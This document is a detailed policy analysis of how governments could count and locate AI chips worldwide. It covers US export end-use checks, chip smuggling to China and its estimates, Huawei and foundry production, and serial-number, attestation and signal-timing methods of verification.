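During the audited period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. In 2024 the officers were in Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and the analyst was in Canada. Of the five countries where BIS has just begun to require licenses because of diversion, only Singapore had an officer. Officers also cover neighboring countries, but BIS can check buyers outside the officers' regions only every two or three years.

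If 11 officers had carried out 88 percent of the 2025 checks, each would have made about 147 visits, or nearly three a week. BIS may have more officers now. It reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026, and the auditors say Congress recently provided money specifically to hire export control officers.

The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). That would be a 64 percent increase.

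Senator Elizabeth Warren is more pessimistic about BIS's capacity. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and asked how many people had left BIS. The letter does not mention end-use checks. The 20 percent figure covers the whole department, so both accounts could be true.

She also complained that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 9, 2025, so buyers whose end-use checks went badly may have been less worried about being listed.

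BIS and its auditors also disagree about how many checks are enough. The auditors pointed out that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or harmless, and that sending officers to inspect farm products would make no sense. BIS is right that this percentage means little. The share of high-risk shipments that BIS checks would be a better measure, and the auditors recommended that BIS work out how many of those shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

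The more important limit for a census is the total number of checks BIS can make. Hundreds of data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of power, according to the 2023 estimate cited earlier. Visiting each of the foreign ones once a year would take up much of BIS's current capacity, leaving less for checks on every other controlled product. Keeping a register current to within 90 days, as MIRI's draft treaty requires, would take at least four times as many visits.

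### Checks in China

BIS's access is especially limited in China. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments restrict BIS's investigations there. In 2025 they counted six BIS officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024.

A US export control officer might get permission to visit a Chinese company that bought H200s under license, because both governments approved the sale. Looking for smuggled chips would be much harder because no license lists their location. Chinese officials also have little legal reason of their own to help, since selling US-restricted chips is not illegal in China. End-use checks therefore cannot reveal much about the 5 or 6 million H100-equivalents in the country.

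### What a sample of visits can show

A small number of visits can be enough to discover that diversion is happening. Suppose 5 percent of buyers divert their chips and BIS picks buyers at random. Each visit has a 95 percent chance of landing on an honest buyer, so the chance that *n* visits all do is 0.95ⁿ. To bring that below 5 percent, BIS needs:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Making 59 visits, only about 3 percent of the number BIS made in 2025, gives a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one diverter. If officers recognize diversion only half the time, they need 119 visits for the same chance of detecting one.

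Measuring how common diversion is takes far more work. If one of the 59 buyers were found to have diverted chips, the true share of buyers who divert could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. To estimate a share of 5 percent to within one percentage point, BIS would need about 1,825 random visits, almost as many as it made for all products in 2025.

BIS chooses buyers to check because they look suspicious, as it should for enforcement, so the diversion rate it finds may not hold for all buyers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 buyers look suspicious, and 40 of those 100 are diverting chips, as are 10 of the other 900. If BIS visits 50 of the suspicious buyers, it will catch about 20 diverters, or 40 percent of those it visits. Applying that rate to all 1,000 buyers would give an estimate of 400 diverters, when there are only 50. The estimate could also be too low if BIS's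 specialists suspected the wrong companies.

A statistician could correct for this if they knew how likely BIS was to choose each buyer, but the auditors found that specialists kept no record of the analysis behind their choices. One specialist searched transactions from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not seem to use BIS's own targeting guidelines. BIS could make the results much more useful by choosing 59 buyers of AI chips at random each year and keeping those results separate.

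The same problem affects location trackers. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes US authorities hiding them in shipments they already suspected. The trackers can reveal a smuggling route, but not what share of all shipments take it.

Even a perfect estimate of the share of buyers that divert chips would not give the number of chips diverted, because a few buyers account for most of the volume. Two of the alleged cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 diverted or missing chips. A random sample of buyers could easily miss both. A census should therefore give large buyers a higher chance of selection, and probably include the very largest every time.

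### Favorable results go out of date

If an officer counts 1,250 servers in Johor on March 1 and the operator ships 400 of them away on March 8, BIS's file will still show a favorable rating and a count that is 400 too high. At sites that BIS revisits only every two or three years, the error could outlast several training runs. If 1 percent of servers left their recorded sites each month, 21 percent would be gone after two years.

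Visits by the seller have the same weakness. Epoch's list includes an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. Epoch counts these chips as smuggled, even though the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed.

More frequent visits would help, but the cost grows with the number of sites. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds only two workable ways to verify a chip's location: physical inspection and a remote check that times signals to the chip. It judges the remote check to be cheaper at scale.

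### Cases in which the papers were wrong

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers made by the US company Super Micro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a company co-founder, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The sales paperwork would have shown a Southeast Asian buyer. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of the servers to China, but they allege that most of the rest also went there.

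According to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. An official could have noticed this without opening any of them. Based on power figures for the Abilene data center, 40,000 B200s alone would need more than 80 megawatts, so a buyer without a large data center could not have been running them.

A second case involved Hao Global, part of the $160 million network described earlier, which allegedly passed some exports off as purchases by American customers. According to a plea agreement, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $53 million, a third of the network's total, which also included attempted exports. Moving the full $160 million of chips from the United States to China in a census, based on the charges, would therefore have overstated China's share.

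Singapore has also arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Epoch lists two cases whose values add up to that amount and estimates that they involved about 15,600 H100s in total.

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company mentioned earlier in connection with $12 billion of reported deals, is a more ambiguous case. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips could be in a warehouse or on their way to a new building, and Epoch's model allows for none having been diverted. Checking one order at a time is inadequate because an officer could have found real servers at every Megaspeed site and still missed the gap. To find it, someone had to add up the chips at all the sites and compare the total with imports.

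C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined who owns a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips, the same value Bloomberg reported for Megaspeed's imports. It also found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

### Estimates of total smuggling

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a co-author of the CSET report, cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not name the source, but it is probably Epoch's estimate of 466,000 chips. Those chips are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s because many are more powerful Blackwells.

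Epoch calculated this total in two ways. The first starts with cases prosecutors and journalists have reported, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations and chips that never arrived, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has become public. Its middle guess for that share is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent.

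The estimated total of chips diverted to China depends largely on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for AI chips. BIS may also know of cases that outsiders don't, since it had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public.

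Epoch's second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide and the methods draw on some of the same cases.

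Two other estimates are lower. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS, covered only 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure to 2025. The table shows Epoch's comparison of the medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
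| ChinaTalk analyst | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk's builds directly on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch borrowed CNAS's approach and some of its numbers for the black market. Epoch's total in H100-equivalents is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The US government may have better figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

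Customs data offer a partial check that is independent of these models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would represent about 80,000 chips if it consisted entirely of AI servers at $40,000 per chip. Ordinary servers and differences in how the two countries record goods in transit could each account for part of it.

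Diversion would make a census count chips in the wrong country, but it would not change the world total. If Epoch's country shares still held at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and countries other than China and the United States had 3.6 million. If the paperwork for all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents listed buyers in those other countries, the records would overstate the stock there by 18 percent and understate China's by a third.

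## Chips that US export records never cover

Some AI chips are missing from US files because nobody who makes, sells or uses them deals with BIS. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can make a chip for Huawei that goes to a data center in Shenzhen without anyone having a reason to fill in a US form. Other chips come from foundries that follow US rules, such as TSMC, but leave the factory under a false description or an exemption that requires no report. Counting Chinese-made chips takes evidence from outside the US government, but BIS could collect much better records than it does now on chips from TSMC and similar foundries.

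### Chinese output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, made about 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which expects 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia. Its estimate combines three models, with memory from several sources:

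| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 40,000 |

The last column is calculated from Epoch's total. Both versions of the 950 perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives them a TPP of 8,000, or half an H100's. Subtracting the 950s leaves about 340,000 H100-equivalents for the 910Cs, or 0.8 of an H100 each. The 910C, though older, probably scores higher because its two processor dies are larger, at about 665 square millimeters each compared with 400 in the 950.

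Reports about Huawei can mix up chips and dies. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* describes a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including dies in inventory. The chips in Epoch's 1.5 million figure have two dies each, so the plan would produce only about 800,000 of them, roughly half that figure.

Huawei's expected revenue is another reason to be cautious about the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That would be about $8,000 per chip, whereas Epoch assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950PR may be much cheaper, Huawei may be keeping many chips for its own use, or it may be making fewer than Epoch thinks.

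Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is targeting 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If each were equivalent to between a third and a half of an H100, they would add 170,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. The target looks ambitious given the memory supply. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all of the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much. Huawei's share is enough for those 240,000 950DTs, which would leave enough for only about 70,000 similar chips. Cambricon would have to share that remainder with Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, or find other memory.

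Ascends are also harder to use for training than their speed suggests. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. A census should still count Ascends at their full computing power, because better software could make them more useful without anyone buying or moving a chip. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due this quarter, connects 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100-equivalents. In theory, three of these systems would have nearly enough computing power for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations.

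### Factory yields and memory

US controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes. This raises costs and leaves more dies with defects. Large dies suffer most, because a single defect can ruin one. A simple model is:

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area)

If half of the 950's 4-square-centimeter dies work, there are about 0.17 defects per square centimeter. At that defect rate, only 32 percent of dies the size of the 910C's would work. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller.

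SMIC would have ample capacity to make Ascends even if yields were poor. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. The 1.07 million 950s in Epoch's estimate would need about 2,500 wafers a month if half the dies work, and about 6,200 if a fifth do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which it calls a conservative estimate. Phone chips and other designers use some of that capacity, but a shortage of processor silicon is unlikely to be the main limit on Huawei's production. SMIC's capacity is therefore a poor basis for estimating the number of Ascends. It also excludes the factories Huawei is building for itself.

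Memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would reach just 1 million or so H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

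Slow production also complicates a halt. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At a rate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s a year, roughly 700,000 could be in production, and so outside any data center, on the day a halt began.

### The US claim over Ascend chips

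BIS claims authority over some of these chips. On May 13, 2025, it issued guidance saying that Huawei had probably designed or made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D with US software, technology or equipment, and therefore needed a license it didn't have. Another US rule bars anyone from knowingly buying, selling, using or servicing goods involved in an export violation. On BIS's reading, a company that uses Ascends in its data center may be breaking US law even if it has never dealt with an American supplier. BIS first announced that using Ascends anywhere in the world was a violation, then softened this to a warning about the risk of one.

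This claim doesn't help count chips, because a company in Shenzhen will not apply to BIS for permission to use Chinese chips. The guidance could even make counting harder outside China, since a foreign owner who reported having Ascends would give BIS evidence of a possible violation.

Huawei has been exploring foreign markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). No reliable public figure exists for how many chips it has exported, but its shortage at home suggests that the number is small. If Huawei sold a SuperPoD to a Malaysian company, the sale would appear in Chinese export declarations and Malaysian import records. It would not appear in Malaysia's special permits for AI chips, because those cover only US chips.

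### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Many of the chips that Huawei sold as Chinese in 2024 and 2025 contained processor dies made in Taiwan. The United States had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research company TechInsights took apart Ascend 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC dies inside. According to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. TSMC made about $500 million of wafers for Sophgo and faces a possible penalty of $1 billion.

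The letter mentions "millions" of dies, and The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than 2.9 million. The two figures are consistent but not independent, because the letter also relies on SemiAnalysis. If a wafer cost $10,000, then $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. About 80 of the large dies fit on each wafer, for a total of 4 million, so 2.9 million good dies would mean a yield of 72 percent, which is plausible for TSMC.

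Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, or more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends of all kinds in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the TSMC dies could have supplied all of them.

A search of US license files would not have found these dies. Sophgo had misdescribed them, so no application listed them as AI chips for Huawei. TSMC's order book would have shown the correct quantity but the wrong customer. Only a physical examination of finished chips linked them to Huawei.

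### The 2025 foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Before this rule, a foundry had to judge from a customer's specifications whether a chip was powerful enough to need a license. A dishonest customer could understate the chip's performance, and contracts sometimes prevented the foundry from examining the design. Customers could also order a die that appeared not to need a license and have another company package several together.

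The new rule reverses the starting assumption by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that any processor they handle made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, falls under 3A090 and is meant for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the data-center presumption matters because some chips are not subject to the worldwide license requirement if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

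The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, in most cases 30 billion. An H100 has 80 billion. For the transistor route, the company that packages the chip must check the count. That company must be either the foundry itself, working outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or a packager on BIS's approved list. The process and the transistor count are harder to fake than a performance claim because the companies that make the chip can verify them.

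The amount of information that BIS receives depends on which of these routes the foundry uses:

| Designer or chip | Condition | Report to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has vetted the company and put it on a public list | None |
| Authorized designer | Headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, with no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and willing to supply information | Quarterly report from the foundry |
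| Other designer, small chip | Foundry or approved packager verifies the transistor count | None |
| Other designer, large chip | BIS grants a license if the sale needs one | License application |

The original lists had 24 packagers and 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that there is no similar list of approved foundries.

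The quarterly reports cover authorized designers, which are mostly newer or less familiar customers. For each, the foundry sends BIS the company's name and address, a completed vetting form, and the name and quantity of every controlled chip it sold to that company that quarter. It must also give the model number, if known. The form covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. Reports are due about a month after the quarter ends. The most recent, for the three months to October 31, 2026, were due on November 30.

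BIS may not have a complete set of the foundries' reports. The first were due on May 31, 2025, 18 days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, so a foundry could have argued that its own obligations had lapsed too. In August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China was still asking BIS to state that those obligations still applied. As far as he knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to comply.

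### Fewer ways around the presumption

The November 2026 rule removes the transistor-count routes for designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly restricted countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The foundry now needs a license unless such a designer qualifies as approved or authorized. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI processor into dies that are each below the transistor limit.

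TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer had a US license, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Chinese designers can generally still use older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' owners, packagers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in other countries.

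One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19. If TSMC verified those chips by transistor count, it did not have to file a quarterly report on them. Nobody has published the quantities, so anyone counting the chips would have to ask TSMC for its old order records.

The change will probably produce fewer new records than it might seem. BIS may receive license applications for some designers in Singapore or Malaysia, but many Chinese orders will stop or move to SMIC, which does not report to BIS.

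### Using foundry reports for a census

Despite these gaps, foundries are one of the best places to count AI chips. Only a few companies can make them. Each die is made once, however many times the finished chip changes hands, so foundry records avoid the double counting that invoices can cause. Even if a customer lies about what a die is for, as Sophgo did, the foundry still knows how many it made.

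Suppose TSMC reported making 1 million working dies for Nvidia's B200 in a quarter. Each B200 uses two dies, so if 96 percent of packages work, Nvidia should have 480,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia then reported selling 400,000 and storing 50,000, an inspector would know to ask about the other 30,000. The packager's records could show whether they were still unfinished.

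The current reports cannot be used for this check because they leave out approved designers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied about 97 percent of the computing power in the end-of-2025 shipment figures cited earlier, and each company or its parent is approved. Huawei supplied most of the rest.

Foundries' reports may cover even less from the middle of 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status, and they can then remain authorized for 180 days. Foundries no longer have to report on designers that BIS approves. BIS expects the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers.

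BIS could fix this by requiring the same report for approved designers. The form already covers the model and quantity, and in the 2025 rule BIS reserved the right to impose reporting duties on approved companies that raise security concerns. A requirement covering all approved designers would probably need another rule. Nvidia and others would object to giving BIS detailed production figures, but foundries already have those figures, so the extra work would be small.

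Complete foundry reports would give a government a reliable total of new chips to compare with the declarations of designers and data center owners, but they would not show where the chips are now. To cover chips already in use, the government would also need several years of the foundries' past records.

### Counting China's stock without US files

No comparable report exists for SMIC. If China joined a halt, the best source would be a Chinese declaration based on the records of SMIC, Huawei and data center operators, and other governments would need a way to check it.

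Memory sales offer one way to check how many Ascends were made before 2027. Most of the high-bandwidth memory in Ascends so far came from Samsung and SK Hynix, whose invoices should show how many stacks they sold to Chinese buyers before December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the memory stockpiled by then was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascends. The invoices would miss smuggled memory, and they will become less useful as Chinese suppliers take over. CXMT's output would then be the main limit on Ascend production to estimate, but outsiders know less about it.

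Company accounts, power use and satellite images can help too, though a data center looks much the same from above whether it contains Ascends or smuggled Nvidia chips. Buying a few Chinese chips and taking them apart would show who made the dies and memory, as it did in the Sophgo case.

For now, a rough total has to come from adding separate estimates:

| Source of chips in China | Millions of H100-equivalents |
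|---|---|
| Legal Nvidia purchases and Chinese-made chips through 2025 | 1.1 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips through 2025 | 0.66 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 0.88 |
| Cambricon's output in 2026, if it meets its target | 0.2 |
| Licensed H200s in 2026 | 0.08 |
| **Total, without 2026 smuggling** | **2.9** |

This is about half of the 5 or 6 million you get by applying China's 10 percent share of past deliveries to the world's stock at the end of 2026. Smuggling in 2026 could explain part of the difference, but to explain all of it, smuggling would have to be several times as large as in the previous two years combined. More likely, China's share has fallen while Nvidia's sales elsewhere have grown, so 5 or 6 million is probably too high.

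The lower figure is also uncertain. Epoch's range for smuggling through 2025 extends to 1.6 million, and Epoch thinks Huawei's 2026 output could be as much as 6 percent of Nvidia's, or roughly 1.4 million. Together, these figures would raise the total to about 4.4 million, not counting any smuggling in 2026. Outsiders could therefore find a Chinese declaration of either 2.5 million or 4 million H100-equivalents reasonable, although the difference is enough for more than a hundred 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

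## Matching company records to individual chips

Licenses, invoices and inventory reports mostly link a company to a number of chips. A license for 10,000 chips doesn't identify any of them. If one file records 10,000 chips and another records 4,000, an analyst cannot tell whether there are 14,000 chips in total or whether the 4,000 are among the 10,000.

### One batch in four records

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example receives all 10,000 of its H200s and installs them in Johor. Over the next year, it does the following with separate parts of the batch:

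- It leases 4,000 to an AI company in Singapore, which uses them over the internet.
- It moves 2,000 to its own data center in Thailand, under a reexport license.
- It sells 1,000 to a Malaysian hosting company, under a license for an in-country transfer.

| Record | Chips |
|---|---|
| License for the original sale | 10,000 |
| License for the move to Thailand | 2,000 |
| License for the sale in Malaysia | 1,000 |
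| Singapore company's statement of the chips it runs | 4,000 |
| **Sum of the records** | **17,000** |
| **Chips in the batch** | **10,000** |

An analyst who realized that the two later licenses covered chips from the original sale could reduce the sum to 14,000. The analyst would need a copy of the lease to remove the other 4,000, because the Singapore company might be renting from several cloud companies.

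A survey could also miss the leased chips. If the form asks how many chips each company "has", the cloud company might leave out the 4,000 because someone else is using them, and the Singapore company might leave them out because it doesn't own them. The total would then be 6,000, even though both companies answered honestly.

Serial numbers would prevent both errors. The four records would contain 17,000 numbers, 7,000 of them repeats, leaving 10,000 chips. The latest entry for each number would show where the chip was supposed to be. If the survey left out the leased chips, their numbers would still be in the seller's shipping list, and an analyst could ask what had happened to them.

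Serial numbers alone would not reveal an unreported sale. If the hosting company sold 400 of its chips to a dealer without reporting it, the chips would stay on its list until someone checked. The check would show which 400 were missing, and if one later turned up in Shenzhen, its serial number would link it to the hosting company.

### Serial numbers, identity keys and warranty files

AI hardware already has several identifiers:

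| Identifier | What it identifies | Who normally has the list |
|---|---|---|
| Server serial number | A machine, often with eight chips | Server maker and owner |
| Board serial number | The board that carries a chip | Chip designer, server maker and owner |
| Identity key | The chip itself | Chip designer, which can recognize its own chips' keys |
| Warranty file | A server or board, with a customer's name | Server maker or chip designer |

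No US rule appears to require anyone to report these identifiers for all AI chips. The closest existing rule requires companies that export high-performance computers to certain countries to report the computers' serial numbers to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs.

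The makers' databases are probably the best place to start. Like invoices, each covers only part of the chain from chip designer to data center, but matching serial numbers across them would link the sales of each chip and avoid counting it twice.

Warranty files can show where a chip ended up, because a customer with a broken board has to identify the board and say where to send the replacement. However, few boards break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45 boards a year, so warranty claims would confirm the location of only a tiny fraction of its chips. A register also needs both board and server numbers, because a server keeps its own number when one of its chips is replaced.

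Serial-number labels are easy to copy. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China.

An identity key is harder to fake. It is a secret number stored inside the chip, and the chip uses it to prove which chip it is:

1. A checking computer sends the chip a new random number.
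2. The chip combines the random number with its secret key to produce a digital signature.
3. The checking computer tests the signature against a public key that the chip's designer has certified.

The process is called attestation. Copying an old answer doesn't work, because the random number changes every time. The scheme fails if someone extracts the secret key, since another device could then answer in the chip's place.

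### Proposals for a chip registry

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Ideally, it would cover reexports as well as exports from the United States, though they doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. BIS could use the registry to cross-check companies' reports and look for patterns of diversion.

They would also have BIS use it to pick random serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or another approved office, which would examine and return them. The short deadline would make it harder to bring a chip back from another country in time. They suggest starting with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

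CSET, however, judged in its September 2026 study of location verification that such mail-in checks fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that staff receiving the chips would have to recognize replicas and swapped labels.

The study's most useful recommendation for a census is to make one organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes hands. That could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. If each seller were responsible only for its own customer, the 1,000 chips in the example could stop being tracked at the second or third sale.

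A registry with tens of millions of entries would be fairly small for a commercial database. Keeping it current would be harder, because owners would have to report every sale, move and replacement, including those that don't need a license.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Location verification tests whether a chip is near the place in the registry. A computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number over the internet and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

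greatest possible distance = 300 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometers away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fiber than in a vacuum, cables don't run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to produce its signature. Each millisecond spent producing the signature adds 150 kilometers to the limit.

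A slow response is weak evidence of where a chip is. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometers from the landmark, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and the delay could just be due to a busy network. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest time. Using several landmarks also helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

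*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a rented AI chip. The measured times ruled out nine of eleven false data center locations and were consistent with the true one. One of the 169 responding probes recorded an impossibly short time, probably because its listed location was wrong, so the probes' locations need checking too.

The method is too imprecise to replace a site address. The area within 450 kilometers of Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Indonesia, so the method can't even establish which country a chip is in. It can show that a chip registered in Johor has not gone to China, which is mostly what export enforcers need to know. A halt census would also have to identify the building the chip was in.

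Location checks have other weaknesses. Operators can interfere with network delays, and someone who takes control of a landmark can falsify its measurements. A chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, and one that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or hidden. At the failure rate above, about 11 of every 10,000 chips should fail each quarter, so an inspector might reasonably ignore a dozen unresponsive chips but should ask for an explanation if there are 400.

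### What CSET found

CSET chose physical inspections and timed signals over mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation because it judged that only the first two were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the methods' costs. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The study still recommends inspections for following up leads, because an inspector could find out who had removed a chip, while a timed signal might show only that it was not where it should be.

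The paper calls the cost of timed signals feasible but "non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald give an older estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The upper annual figure is roughly the price of 400 H100s. These estimates don't include the investigators needed to follow up on alerts, who could easily cost more than the servers.

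CSET expects location verification to generate leads for BIS and make smuggling more expensive, but it warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET would let companies test different methods before BIS decided whether to require a particular one. It would also have a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks to avoid a conflict of interest, which seems sensible because Nvidia would otherwise be checking chips it had sold.

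### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report a chip's identity and location. It estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to Avellar and Grunewald. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use the software so that they could verify their chips for BIS audits.

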